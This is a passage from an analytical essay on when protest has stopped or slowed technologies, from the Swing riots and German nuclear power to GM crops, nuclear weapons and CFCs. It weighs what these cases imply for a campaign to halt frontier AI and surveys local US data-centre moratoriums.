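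This difference alone doesn't show that the machines caused riots. Farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble, which would hide some of the effect, or something else may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to estimate the effect. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. If clay affects riots only by discouraging the use of these machines, comparing clay parishes with others isolates the machines' effect. By this method, each extra recorded machine caused 6.4 to 6.6 more riots, while the simple comparison gives fewer than 0.4.

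The larger estimate, 6.5 riots per machine, would imply 3,900 riots for the roughly 600 machines in the data, which is more than the total number that took place. Each recorded machine probably stands for many that nobody advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those, or 11 percent, had appeared in the advertisements. If the records missed machines at that rate everywhere, each real machine caused about 0.7 riots. That is still a large effect, since the average parish had 0.3 riots.

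The method also assumes that wheat farming had no other connection with unrest. Caprettini and Voth found that before 1830, parishes with lighter soil were no more violent than the rest. This supports the assumption, though too little violence was recorded before 1830 for a strong test. Farmers had been adopting the machines faster since about 1810, so the finding also means that labourers tolerated them for some time. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium probably helped to set off the riots. Anger over a technology can evidently build up for years before an event triggers open unrest.

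Labourers were less likely to riot over machines if they could leave. The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers had kept animals. In an LSE blog post, Caprettini and Voth suggest that modern societies should consider welfare and alternative jobs instead of slowing the adoption of technology.

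The state put down the Swing riots too. Army units restored order, and the authorities carried out 19 of the 252 death sentences that courts passed and transported nearly 500 people to Australia. But the labourers had attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830, and many farmers did not replace them. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale, and that the riots were the most effective machine breaking of the century. Mokyr agrees that the riots slowed the machines' spread.

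The evidence on how long the delay lasted is weaker. Caprettini and Voth's 2017 working paper, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed "for decades" in areas with riots. The published 2020 article does not include this finding, so the finding deserves less confidence than the link between machines and riots. Steam-powered threshing spread widely in the 1840s and 1850s, so a delay of 10 to 20 years in much of southern England seems plausible, but not a permanent halt.

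### Why the labourers may have achieved more

Mokyr expects resistance to succeed when the people who lose from a new technology live close together, have strong traditions and know how to organise. He suggests that handloom weavers failed partly because they were too spread out. But farm labourers succeeded even though they were more scattered still, had almost no unions and were among the poorest workers in England. Their success probably owed more to the people who owned the machines.

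A threshing machine saved a farmer fairly little. Labourers without winter work claimed poor relief, which local farmers and other ratepayers had to fund. Farms were also hard to defend because their barns and grain stacks stood in open country.

Suppose a threshing machine saves a farmer £20 a winter in wages, after its own costs. The laid-off men claim £12 in relief, of which this farmer pays a quarter, or £3, so the machine leaves the farmer £17 better off. But a 5 percent chance that an angry labourer burns £400 worth of crops costs the farmer £20 on average, and the farmer does better to go back to flails. A mill owner has power looms that save £2,000 a year and a factory worth £8,000. The owner would give up the looms only if the chance of arson exceeded 25 percent a year, and can afford guards. These invented figures show how the same threat could stop one machine and not another.

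Foreign competition also mattered less on farms. The Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports from 1815 to 1846, protected English farmers who went back to threshing by hand. A cotton manufacturer who gave up power looms could lose customers to mills nearby or in France.

Many farmers and magistrates sympathised with the rioters. Some farmers wanted the labourers to direct their anger at the landlords and clergy, who collected rent and tithes from farmers. In Norfolk, magistrates advised farmers to stop using threshing machines. Lord Melbourne, the Home Secretary, rebuked magistrates for giving such advice, defending the machines even as local officials and owners were giving them up.

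The labourers therefore forced farmers to stop using the machines without forcing the state to act. This was enough because each farmer could decide separately to stop, and each one who did reduced the number of machines in use. A similar campaign over AI would have to frighten a handful of rich companies, whose guarded buildings are more like Cartwright's mill than a Kentish barn. A model can also serve customers anywhere from one place, so a company that withdrew from one town would give up very little.

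The riots may also have unintentionally helped to bring about the Reform Act of 1832. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck argued in 2015 that the unrest did this by making revolution seem more likely. But the Act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, many of whom owned machines or profited from them. Few farm labourers could vote until 1884.

### Mokyr on interests

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, starts from the idea that people who resist machines are usually rational. A worker who has spent years learning a skill loses that investment when a machine makes the skill useless, and may be too old to learn another. Owners of old equipment resist less, because they can buy the new equipment too. This is why the owners of water mills did little to oppose steam engines.

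People who dislike a technology also have a reason to take the decision away from the market. In a market, someone who wants a new product can buy it, but someone who objects can only refuse to buy it, which is no different from being indifferent. Mokyr expresses a society's way of deciding as

*G* = *a G*<sub>M</sub> + *b G*<sub>D</sub> + (1 − *a* − *b*) *G*<sub>V</sub>,

where *G*<sub>M</sub> is a decision by the market, *G*<sub>D</sub> is a decision by some authorised group, such as a parliament, a court or a panel of experts, and *G*<sub>V</sub> is a popular vote. The weights *a* and *b* can stand for the share of cases decided in each way. If the market decides 70 percent of cases and officials 25 percent, voters directly decide only 5 percent. Much of the conflict over technology is about these weights. The croppers wanted courts to decide about gig mills under the law of 1551. By repealing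 that law, Parliament left the decision to mill owners.

Mokyr argues that Britain industrialised early because its government consistently sided with innovators, even though British workers resisted as much as workers elsewhere. In France, workers' associations in the paper trade used sabotage and arson for much of the eighteenth century to delay a machine that turned rags into pulp. Mokyr's argument explains why machines spread in Britain, but not why the government became such a reliable ally of their owners. His account of interests helps explain this, since the owners grew richer and better at lobbying as industry expanded. But croppers and guilds had strong interests too, and rulers had listened to them for centuries.

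### Frey on foreign rivals

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, explains the change more directly in *The Technology Trap* (2019). Rulers used to block machines that replaced workers because unrest could remove them from power, while most of the gains went to others. Competition between states changed this. A country that refused machines would become poorer than its rivals and less able to pay for wars, so rulers came to fear falling behind more than riots. An online *Book review* also stresses the role Frey gives to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which moved power from the crown to Parliament and made politics friendlier to industry.

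After crowds destroyed spinning machines in Lancashire in 1779, local magistrates resolved that getting rid of the machines would only move them to other countries and harm British trade. Britain also banned exports of textile machinery until 1843 to try to keep it from rivals. Even a government that usually deferred to guilds could overrule them when a product had military value. Mokyr describes how three Parisian coppersmiths invented an improved helmet in the 1560s. The armourers' guild claimed the sole right to make such equipment, but King Charles IX overruled it.

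The timing fits the rivalry explanation less well, because European states fought one another almost constantly in the seventeenth century, when cities and the Emperor were banning ribbon looms. So rivalry alone cannot have been enough. It may have mattered only once machines became important to national income, which ribbon looms never were. Governments also needed the means to suppress unrest. Leiden's town council could not have sent 12,000 soldiers against its weavers, but the British government of 1812 had a large wartime army.

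### Acemoglu and Robinson on threatened rulers

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) focuses on rulers' fear of losing power. In its model, a ruler can adopt, at no cost, a technology that raises output from *A* to *αA*, where *α* is greater than 1. Citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler. Replacing the ruler costs them *zA* if the ruler blocked the technology and *z′A* if the ruler adopted it. On average *z′* is lower than *z*, because new technology disrupts society and may enrich the ruler's opponents. Rulers want to tax the extra output, but they might not be in power to do so. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the "political replacement effect".

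In a simplified example, a ruler who stays in power collects 100 after blocking a technology and 130 after adopting it, while one who loses power collects nothing.

| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping power: block | Chance of keeping power: adopt | Expected revenue: block | Expected revenue: adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 98% | 90% | 98 | 117 |
| Fairly secure but threatened | 80% | 55% | 80 | 71.5 |
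| Facing strong competition | 40% | 50% | 40 | 65 |
| Threatened, with a dangerous foreign rival | 50% | 50% | 50 | 65 |

A secure ruler can withstand some disruption. A ruler facing strong competition is unlikely to stay in power without delivering growth. Only a ruler between these two extremes blocks new technology, and even that ruler may allow it when there is a foreign rival, because a backward country may lose a war.

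Acemoglu and Robinson place Britain's landed aristocracy in the first group, and the monarchies of Russia and Austria-Hungary in the second. Emperor Francis I of Austria restricted new factories in Vienna because he did not want workers gathering there. Austrian officials came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution", in the words of the historian Alexander Gerschenkron. By 1860 Britain's industrial output per person was about six times Austria-Hungary's and eight times Russia's. Russia's rulers began to industrialise in earnest after losing the Crimean War in 1856, and the kind of revolution they had feared followed in 1905.

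The theory explains the behaviour of emperors better than that of town councils. In the model, new technology raises every citizen's output, so it makes nobody poorer in the way that power looms impoverished handloom weavers. The model can explain why a tsar feared the factory workers that railways would create, but not directly why Leiden's council gave in to people whom a loom would impoverish. It is also hard to tell how secure a ruler felt except from what the ruler did. Many British aristocrats expected a revolution in 1812 or 1831, though they may seem secure in hindsight.

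### What each theory predicts about AI

On Mokyr's theory, a government facing protest over AI will give most to well-organised groups with expensive skills to protect. Doctors, lawyers and actors can limit the use of AI through licensing rules or contracts that keep it out of particular tasks. A general halt is harder to win because its benefits would go to everyone, so each supporter can leave the protesting to others, while the companies that would lose are few and know exactly what is at stake. The theory also implies that campaigners should try to change who makes the decision. At present a lab mostly decides for itself whether to train a larger model, and the public can object only by not buying it. A law requiring a licence for each large training run would give opponents a regular opportunity to refuse.

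In Frey's theory, foreign rivalry is decisive. When Donald Trump cites China as a reason not to slow AI development, he is reasoning as the Lancashire magistrates did in 1779. If the theory is right, the same protest would have more effect after a credible agreement with China, because the government would lose less by giving in. The theory also predicts that local governments will yield before national ones, because local officials live close to the protesters and do not have to worry about falling behind a foreign army.

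But today's workers can vote, unlike those of 1811. Frey and Rahbari cite a 2017 Pew survey in which 85 percent of Americans supported restricting machines to hazardous work, and they warn that "the Luddite impulse could return". But they note that Trump made his largest gains in 2016 in places that had adopted more robots, so people who lose out to machines may vote for a politician who does not want to stop AI.

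Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests two ways for a government to turn against AI. One is that protest could make it electorally dangerous to continue. In the third row of the table, a government that adopts the technology has a 50 percent chance of surviving. Protesters would have to cut that chance to below about 31 percent before blocking became the better choice, because at 31 percent adopting is worth about 40 (0.31 × 130), the same as blocking. So few Americans vote on the basis of AI that protesters are a long way from that point.

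A government might also come to see AI, or the company that controls it, as a rival for power, and would then have a reason to stop superintelligence even without protests. Mokyr gives a similar example from Tokugawa Japan, where the shoguns suppressed firearms to keep their monopoly on violence, though later historians have found that many villagers kept guns. Investors can accept compensation for a halt, but money would do little to change such a government's mind because, as Acemoglu and Robinson point out, nobody can credibly promise to compensate rulers after they have lost power. The foreign rival in the last row of the table would still give the government a reason to keep developing AI, unless that rival's rulers had the same fear.

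## When protest has stopped or slowed a technology

The farm labourers of 1830 made many farmers give up threshing machines, but the government never gave way. Since the 1950s, however, protest movements have opposed nuclear weapons, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and at least one government has gone on to restrict each of them. It is hard to tell how much of this the protesters caused, because accidents, costs and diplomacy often gave governments other reasons to impose restrictions.

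### Harrison's estimates

Harrison has tried to estimate how many percentage points protests added to or subtracted from the chance of an outcome. For example, if Germany had a 40 percent chance of phasing out nuclear power without protest, an estimate of 10 to 30 points means that protest raised the chance to between 50 and 70 percent.

| Outcome | Increase in its chance because of protest (percentage points) |
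|---|---|
| Harvard researchers cancel SCoPEx, a geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe stops approving genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| Countries pass the first bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| The superpowers sign arms treaties after Reagan's shift | 5–15 |
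| Sweden gives up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Governments tighten the international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

These are Harrison's judgements alone, based on two to five hours of research per case rather than a statistical model, though Harrison studied genetically modified crops at greater length elsewhere. The author asks specialists to point out mistakes.

The estimates are still useful for comparing the cases. Protest gets the most credit where the authorities had little to lose, as with a small university experiment or a food ingredient that shoppers did not want. It gets much less for treaties and decisions to give up weapons. A sceptic would expect this pattern, which suggests that movements win mainly when the authorities lose little by giving in.

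The German figure also depends on which protests one imagines never happened. These could be only the marches that followed the Fukushima accident in 2011, or the whole movement from the early 1970s, including the Green party that grew out of it. The whole movement must have had a larger effect than those marches alone, but Harrison's range does not separate the two.

### Nuclear power in Germany

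All the main West German parties supported nuclear power after the Second World War. Winter (2013), in *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany*, counts 32 commercial reactors built between 1962 and 1989. Nuclear power supplied 30.7 percent of the country's electricity in 1999, the peak year.

Opposition began locally. In 1975 protesters spent nine months occupying the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in a wine-growing area near the French border. According to *Between Grassroots Protest and Green Politics*, local vintners feared for their livelihoods, and others joined them after officials' conduct turned the dispute over the reactor into one about democracy. Winter, a law professor who has acted as counsel in nuclear cases, thinks the alliance between left-wing academics and conservative farmers worked well because it could reach politicians through several channels. The academics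 also produced expert evidence against reactors. They needed to because, according to The Conversation's *Why Germany ditched nuclear before coal*, mainstream experts then regarded nuclear power as the future.

Opponents took their evidence to court, where they argued that operators could not rule out a large accident, that routine emissions endangered health, and that nobody had a safe way to dispose of the waste. They lost most of these cases, and when a lower court cancelled a licence, a higher court usually restored it. Even a win could achieve little. Judges cancelled several permits for the Mülheim-Kärlich reactor, but the operator had already built and started it, and threatened to claim compensation. The state government settled by letting the company transfer the reactor's production allowance to its other plants, which could then run for longer.

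Germany's state governments could block reactors more effectively, because the law divided licensing into steps. A company could need separate permits for a plant's location, foundations, building, machinery and operation, so a movement that lost at one step could fight again at the next. At Wyhl the courts upheld the first permit, but the state government refused to grant any more while the protests continued, and the reactor was never finished.

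DW's *40 years of German anti-nuclear action* lists Brokdorf and Kalkar as failures, because protesters did not prevent construction at either site. About 50,000 people rallied against the Brokdorf reactor in 1981, and it ran until the end of 2021. But Kalkar, a fast breeder reactor that would have run on plutonium, never opened. The government of North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against plutonium technology by the time the reactor was ready, and refused it an operating licence.

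States led by Social Democrats, sometimes together with the Greens, also delayed permits by demanding a great deal of paperwork. The federal environment minister ordered them to speed up, and the Constitutional Court ruled that the minister could do so. A local veto is therefore weak when a national government is determined to override it.

The movement at first relied on local vetoes but later gained influence over the national government too. The Greens entered the federal parliament in 1983. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the much larger Social Democratic party also decided to end nuclear power. *Understanding the German Nuclear Exit*, published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a think tank linked to the Greens, quotes the historian Joachim Radkau, who thinks it "obviously causally related" that Germany has both the strongest anti-nuclear movement and the strongest Green party.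 The Social Democrats and the Greens formed a government in 1998. Their law of 2002 banned new reactors and gave each existing one a production allowance equal to about 32 years of operation.

In 2010 a new centre-right government extended these allowances, by an average of eight years for the oldest reactors and 14 for the rest. The Fukushima accident happened a few months later. Angela Merkel, the chancellor, reasoned that if a country as advanced as Japan could not prevent such an accident, Germany had to rethink its position. Her coalition also expected heavy losses in several state elections. Within days the government ordered the seven oldest reactors to stop for three months and kept an eighth, already out of service, shut down. That summer it made those closures permanent and withdrew the extensions.

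This is the best example here of voters compelling a government, since the coalition reversed a law it had passed only months earlier. But Merkel said she acted because she had changed her mind about the risk, and nobody can know whether she would have done so without the elections.

The state lost little by giving in. Winter argues that politicians could safely follow public opinion because the electricity supply looked secure and the four big utilities could move into renewable energy with public support. The government later agreed to pay the utilities €2.4 billion in compensation, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*. That is about 3 percent of the €73 billion in extra profits that Harrison says the 2010 extension had offered them.

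In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate the effects of the reactor closures after Fukushima. Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, which cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from early deaths caused by air pollution.

Winter reported in 2013 that renewables had already made up for most of the lost nuclear power. Both findings can be true, because much of the growth in renewables would have happened anyway and could have replaced coal if the reactors had stayed open. The phase-out did a good deal of harm with little political backlash, because even €8 billion was less than 0.3 percent of Germany's GDP, and a family that loses someone to heart or lung disease is unlikely to blame a closed reactor.

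France kept most of its reactors after Chernobyl and Fukushima, so accidents alone do not explain Germany's decision. In a 1986 comparison of anti-nuclear movements in four countries, the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt argued that their success depended heavily on how open each state was to outsiders. French protesters faced a centralised government with few places where anyone could block a project. France also had much less coal than Germany to use in place of nuclear power.

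The last three German reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the war in Ukraine. Germany's energy minister, Katherina Reiche, called the phase-out "a huge mistake" at a conference in March 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'*. Nuclear Engineering International's *Germany rethinks nuclear phaseout* quotes Chancellor Friedrich Merz calling it a "serious strategic mistake". But Merz also considers the decision irreversible, according to Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree* (2026). In June, however, some former plant managers told the government that a restart was "technically feasible and sensible", World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports.

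Operators are dismantling the reactors, so a restart becomes more expensive every year, and the decision has lasted longer than the political majority that made it. An AI halt would have no such protection against reversal unless it included destroying equipment. Otherwise, the chips and trained models would still exist, and a new government could let companies resume work within weeks.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

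Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have inserted, for example to make a plant survive a weedkiller. They reached European shops in 1996, and public opinion turned against them within three years, with opposition rising from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain.

Harrison attributes this partly to two trigger events unrelated to GM crops. One was the crisis over "mad cow disease", which British ministers admitted in 1996 had probably spread to people who ate beef. The other was the 1997 announcement that scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep. British officials had spent years assuring people that beef was safe, which made similar assurances about GM food less convincing. Harrison adds that campaigners mostly attacked GM crops as unjust, with slogans against companies such as Monsanto, and said less about risk.

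Schurman's *Fighting "frankenfoods"* argues that industry structure was a primary reason for the success of the movement against genetically modified (GM) food, and that scholars of protest had paid too little attention to the structure of the industries that movements target. Seed companies could reach European consumers only through food manufacturers and supermarkets, which had brands to protect and gained little from GM ingredients. Putting pressure on these firms was therefore an effective way for campaigners to hurt the seed companies.

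Suppose a supermarket chain makes a gross profit of £25 million a week, including £100,000 that it saves by using GM soya and maize. If campaigners persuade 1 percent of its customers to shop elsewhere, it loses £250,000 a week. The chain should then drop the ingredients, even if its other customers do not care. Britain's big supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products between March 1998 and the spring of 1999.

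Governments also used their legal power to block new GM crops, which needed approval at European level. Several countries had already banned crops that the European Union (EU) had approved. In June 1999 five governments declared that they would block further approvals until the EU tightened its rules. This led to a de facto moratorium, in which approvals stopped until 2004 although no law prohibited them. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* calls the moratorium "a rare achievement" in EU policymaking, where technical experts and industry usually prevail.

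The movement also affected what companies chose to develop. Schurman and Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food*, describe how some of the world's largest firms invested less in agriculture, concentrated on a few crops or sold their agricultural divisions. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies by Klaus Weber, Hayagreeva Rao and L. G. Thomas, found that protest weakened the executives who championed biotechnology, divided company leaders and made investment seem less certain. Some of the companies then shifted investment away from biotechnology projects in Germany. The study shows that a movement can change a company's decisions without any law, but also that the work may move abroad.

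European governments gave up little by restricting GM crops, because farmers and shoppers could go on using ordinary ones. They never stopped the GM imports that would have been expensive to replace. European farmers feed their animals about 30 million tonnes of imported soya a year, most of it GM, and shops do not have to label the resulting meat, milk and eggs. The movement kept GM crops largely out of Europe's fields and off its food labels, but not out of its food supply. Harrison reports that Europe now grows only one GM crop and accounts for 0.05 percent of the world's GM cultivation.

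Harrison treats the case as evidence that activists can defeat corporate lobbies, since American biotech companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. In 2023, Harrison thought AI companies were probably spending less, but that comparison is out of date. The biotech companies' spending averaged about $23 million a year, less than a fifth of what the AI industry's fund Leading the Future raised in 2025.

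Campaigners who disliked Monsanto's power helped to bring about the strict rules that followed the moratorium, but those rules have mainly kept out small companies. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) report in *UPDATE ON GENE EDITING IN AGRICULTURE IN THE EU* that getting a GM crop approved in the EU often costs several tens of millions of euros, which only large multinationals like Monsanto can afford.

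In 2018 the EU's highest court extended these rules to gene editing, a newer technique that usually makes small changes to a plant's own DNA. But on 17 June 2026 the EU adopted looser ones. EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026) describes two categories:

- Plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional plants once regulators have checked them. Plants that resist weedkillers or make their own insecticide cannot qualify.
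- Plants with larger changes will stay under the GM rules, and any country may still ban farmers from growing them.

International competition helped bring about this change. About ten gene-edited varieties are already approved in the United States, Japan, Canada, China and the Philippines, according to Regnault-Roger and colleagues. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) gives farmers' competitiveness and their dependence on imports as reasons for the new rules. The old rules would also have become difficult to enforce, because conventional tests generally cannot distinguish small edits from natural mutations.

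The new rules do not apply until 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission, and older GM crops remain under the strict rules. Protest has therefore delayed gene-edited crops in Europe by about a decade and GM farming by almost three decades. But other countries kept developing the crops throughout, and a similar delay to AI only in Europe would do little about a dangerous model built in California.

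### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because a country that gives them up may fear a rival that keeps them. In the early 1980s the Nuclear Freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Harrison reports petitions with several million signatures, successful referendums in nine American states and a resolution in the House of Representatives.

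President Ronald Reagan at first suggested that the Soviets were manipulating the protesters, but later told the protesters, "I'm with you". In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and "propose eliminating all nuclear weapons". Harrison believes this change helped lead to the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, and the 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons.

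The campaign never won a freeze. The House resolution was not binding, the Senate rejected a similar one, and the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe in late 1983 despite huge protests there. Reagan won 49 of the 50 states in the 1984 election, though most Americans told pollsters they supported a freeze. Campaigners could block a weapon only through Congress, which in 1985 limited the new MX missile to 50 launchers, half the number Reagan wanted.

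The treaties also required a willing Soviet leader, and Mikhail Gorbachev took power only in 1985. Harrison allows for this by giving protest much less credit for the treaties than for Reagan's change of tone.

The Freeze closely resembles Stop the AI Race's demand that every lab pause if the others do. But checking what happens inside a data centre is harder than counting missile silos from space, which each superpower could do. Arms treaties can also be temporary. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, and New START, which limited both countries' long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

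Protesters had a clearer success in Kazakhstan. Radioactive gas leaked from an underground test at the Soviet Union's Semipalatinsk site in February 1989, and the poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded a movement to close the site. Harrison reports that the movement forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests scheduled for that year. The site closed in 1991, and Nursultan Nazarbayev, who then led the republic, acknowledged that the protests had been essential. The Soviet military still had a site in the Arctic, where it carried out one more test in 1990.

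Closing a test site is different from giving up weapons. Newly independent Kazakhstan inherited more than 1,000 Soviet warheads, and in 1992 Nazarbayev suggested keeping them for a time, citing fear of Russia and the difficulty of dismantling them. American diplomats helped change his mind, as did an American programme that paid for the work and supplied expertise. The last warheads left in 1995. Moscow had kept the launch codes, so Kazakhstan could not easily have used them. Harrison's estimate of 5 to 15 points seems reasonable for the warheads but far too low for the test site, which the table does not list separately.

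Sweden could have built a nuclear bomb by the late 1950s but did not. Protest groups such as the Action Group against Swedish Nuclear Bombs strengthened the opposition, and the ruling Social Democrats' women's federation had come out against the bomb in 1956. But Sweden's leaders also had military and financial reasons not to build one, and Harrison is fairly uncertain how much these groups mattered.

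Harrison concludes from these cases that geopolitical incentives are "not overriding". The evidence supports this for small and medium-sized countries. Neither Sweden nor Kazakhstan was competing to lead the world in nuclear weapons, and both could hope for some outside protection if they did without them. Protest has never made the United States, Russia or China disarm while its rivals kept their weapons. Britain's government might therefore yield to a movement against AI and restrict Google DeepMind, but we can infer little from that about what the American or Chinese government would do.

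### SCoPEx and CFCs

SCoPEx was a planned Harvard experiment in geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate. The researchers hoped to release a small amount of reflective dust high in the atmosphere and study how it behaved. In 2021 they planned a trial flight over northern Sweden to test their equipment, without releasing anything. That February the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of the region, joined Swedish environmental groups in an open letter that warned of catastrophic risks and demanded cancellation. The project's advisory committee responded by postponing the flight until 2022. (Harrison dates the letter to 2022, which cannot be right given this response.) The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

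Protesters could win this dispute quickly because an advisory committee could stop the flight and the university had little money at stake. The press also had a simple story about an indigenous people facing a rich American university with support from Bill Gates. But the protest did not stop others. An American start-up, Make Sunsets, released particles from balloons in Mexico in 2022, and an independent researcher ran secret flights in Britain. Both projects were tiny, but in 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for geoengineering research that could include outdoor experiments.

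Harrison also warns that protest may not be the reason a project is cancelled. The scientists behind the British project SPICE cancelled it in 2012, after more than 50 campaign groups had signed a letter against it. The lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest, because some of the engineers had applied for a patent on a related balloon.

The CFC case involved a much larger industry. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Environmental groups publicised the danger, and the United States moved to ban most CFC sprays in the late 1970s. Spray-can makers had other propellants, so consumers hardly noticed the change.

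In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. In Britain a Friends of the Earth boycott helped turn the aerosol industry in favour of regulation, which made it easier for governments to tighten the protocol in 1990. But the chemical company DuPont had realised that a worldwide ban would create a profitable market for the substitutes it was developing. It might have supported regulation without the boycott, which is why Harrison's estimate for the international rules is so low.

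Countries also had less reason to wait for one another. According to Harrison, even if no other country had joined, the protocol would have brought the United States about $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. A government would have a similar reason to act alone on AI only if it became convinced that its own companies' models were likely to kill its own citizens.

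### Whether the examples were chosen because they succeeded

Harrison looked for cases in which protest might have mattered, so the list is weak evidence of how often protest works. Selecting cases this way also makes it hard to know which conditions matter. Suppose 100 movements try to stop a technology and 10 succeed. If 8 of the 10 successes and 72 of the 90 failures followed an accident, the rate is 80 percent in both groups, and accidents made no difference. They would still look important to someone who studied only the successes.

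One partial remedy is to compare what happened to the same technology in different countries. American farmers, who could buy the same seeds from the same companies as Europeans, plant more than 70 million hectares of GM crops. American campaigners could not turn to national governments able to block a decision made at a higher level, and there had been no recent food scandal on the scale of mad cow disease. France and Germany responded differently to the same nuclear accidents. These comparisons include failed protests as well as successful ones, and they suggest that veto points matter. But countries differ in many other ways, including how people feel about food and nature.

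One clear exception, however it was found, would disprove the claim that states can never be compelled to give up a technology. Germany's 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power comes close. A sceptic can fairly reply that Germany could replace nuclear power, and that no example yet involves a technology as valuable to a government as AI.

### The conditions that recur

Five conditions appear repeatedly in these cases. The entries in the table are rough judgements.

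| Case | Substitute | Veto point | Visible accident | Early stage | Allies in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| GM crops in Europe | Yes | Yes | Unrelated ones | Yes | Yes |
| American Freeze campaign | Existing weapons | Congress, partly | No | No | Some |
| Semipalatinsk | Another test site | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Swedish bomb | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
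| SCoPEx | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CFCs | Yes | No | Yes, from 1985 | No | Yes |
| Frontier AI | For users, partly | Data centres only | Small | No | Few |

Harrison points out that frontier AI models have no obvious substitute, so their makers have less reason than DuPont had to accept a ban. Users would still have the existing models, just as the Freeze would have left both superpowers with thousands of warheads. But that would not satisfy investors funding the next model, or generals who fear that a rival will build it.

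The local veto over data centres in the United States is weaker than the veto German states had over reactors. A German state could stop a reactor by refusing it a permit, but a company whose data centre is turned down in one county can build it in another and train the same model there.

AI has had an accident, the breach at OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026, but it harmed too few people to affect public opinion the way Chernobyl did. Campaigners can take some hope from the GM case, because the events that turned Europeans against GM food did not involve GM food. A scandal over some other technology, or over official assurances about it, might likewise turn people against AI.

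For AI, the early stage has probably passed. Harrison suggests that the best time to protest may have been the 2010s, when universities led the research. When Harrison wrote in 2023, OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. By early 2026 it was worth almost thirty times as much and had far more to lose from a halt. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so a campaign against it might still count as early, as Sweden's campaign against the bomb did. But Sweden had no large companies already making money from each step towards a bomb.

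Every movement in the table that won something from a government had allies inside that government, and finding them can take decades. The German Greens entered the national government 23 years after the occupation at Wyhl. At the same pace, a party that grew out of the AI protests of 2023 would take office in 2046. The GM campaign took only about three years, partly because Green parties already sat in several European governments. AI campaigners who think they have only a few years would do better to win over an established party than to start their own.

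## Local bans on data centres in the United States

Town and county officials in the United States can turn down a data centre themselves, so opponents have not needed allies in the national government. By late 2026, officials in hundreds of places had stopped taking applications for data centres. No other current campaign has gone as far in blocking something AI physically needs. But most of its supporters complain about bills, water and noise, which a company can address without stopping AI.

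### Why a town can refuse a data centre

Training frontier AI takes very large data centres, which are buildings full of computers. To build one, a developer needs land, a grid connection, usually water for cooling, and a local permit. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants a national pause on new data centres, says in its guide *Local Interventions* that towns, cities and counties can use their power over permits to ban construction, forbid existing sites to expand, or pause approvals.

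Owen Hunter (2026) explains in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* that data centres typically need no federal permit. State and local governments therefore make most of the decisions about them. But towns and counties get their powers from their states, and a state legislature can usually take those powers back.

Local officials also have less reason than a president to want data centres. A town that accepts one gets property tax, temporary building work and fairly few permanent jobs. Most of the profit and any military advantage go elsewhere, while residents live with the noise. This case fits well with Frey's theory that local governments yield to protest before national ones.

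### How many places have refused

The best count of local moratoriums comes from the Digital Infrastructure Governance & Society (DIGS) lab at the University of Virginia. Bridges, who leads the lab's database, has written *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* (2026), which describes a shift from aggressive economic incentives for data centres to restrictions on them. According to Hunter, the lab had reviewed more than 300 local moratoriums in force across 45 states by early November 2026. Of those it reviewed, local governments passed 73 in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, more than in the first five months of the year combined. The lab found only 28 from September.

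Among the 126 moratoriums in the lab's database, the most common length is one year. Local governments have extended at least 25 of them. Several in California began as 45-day emergency measures that councils then extended by months or years.

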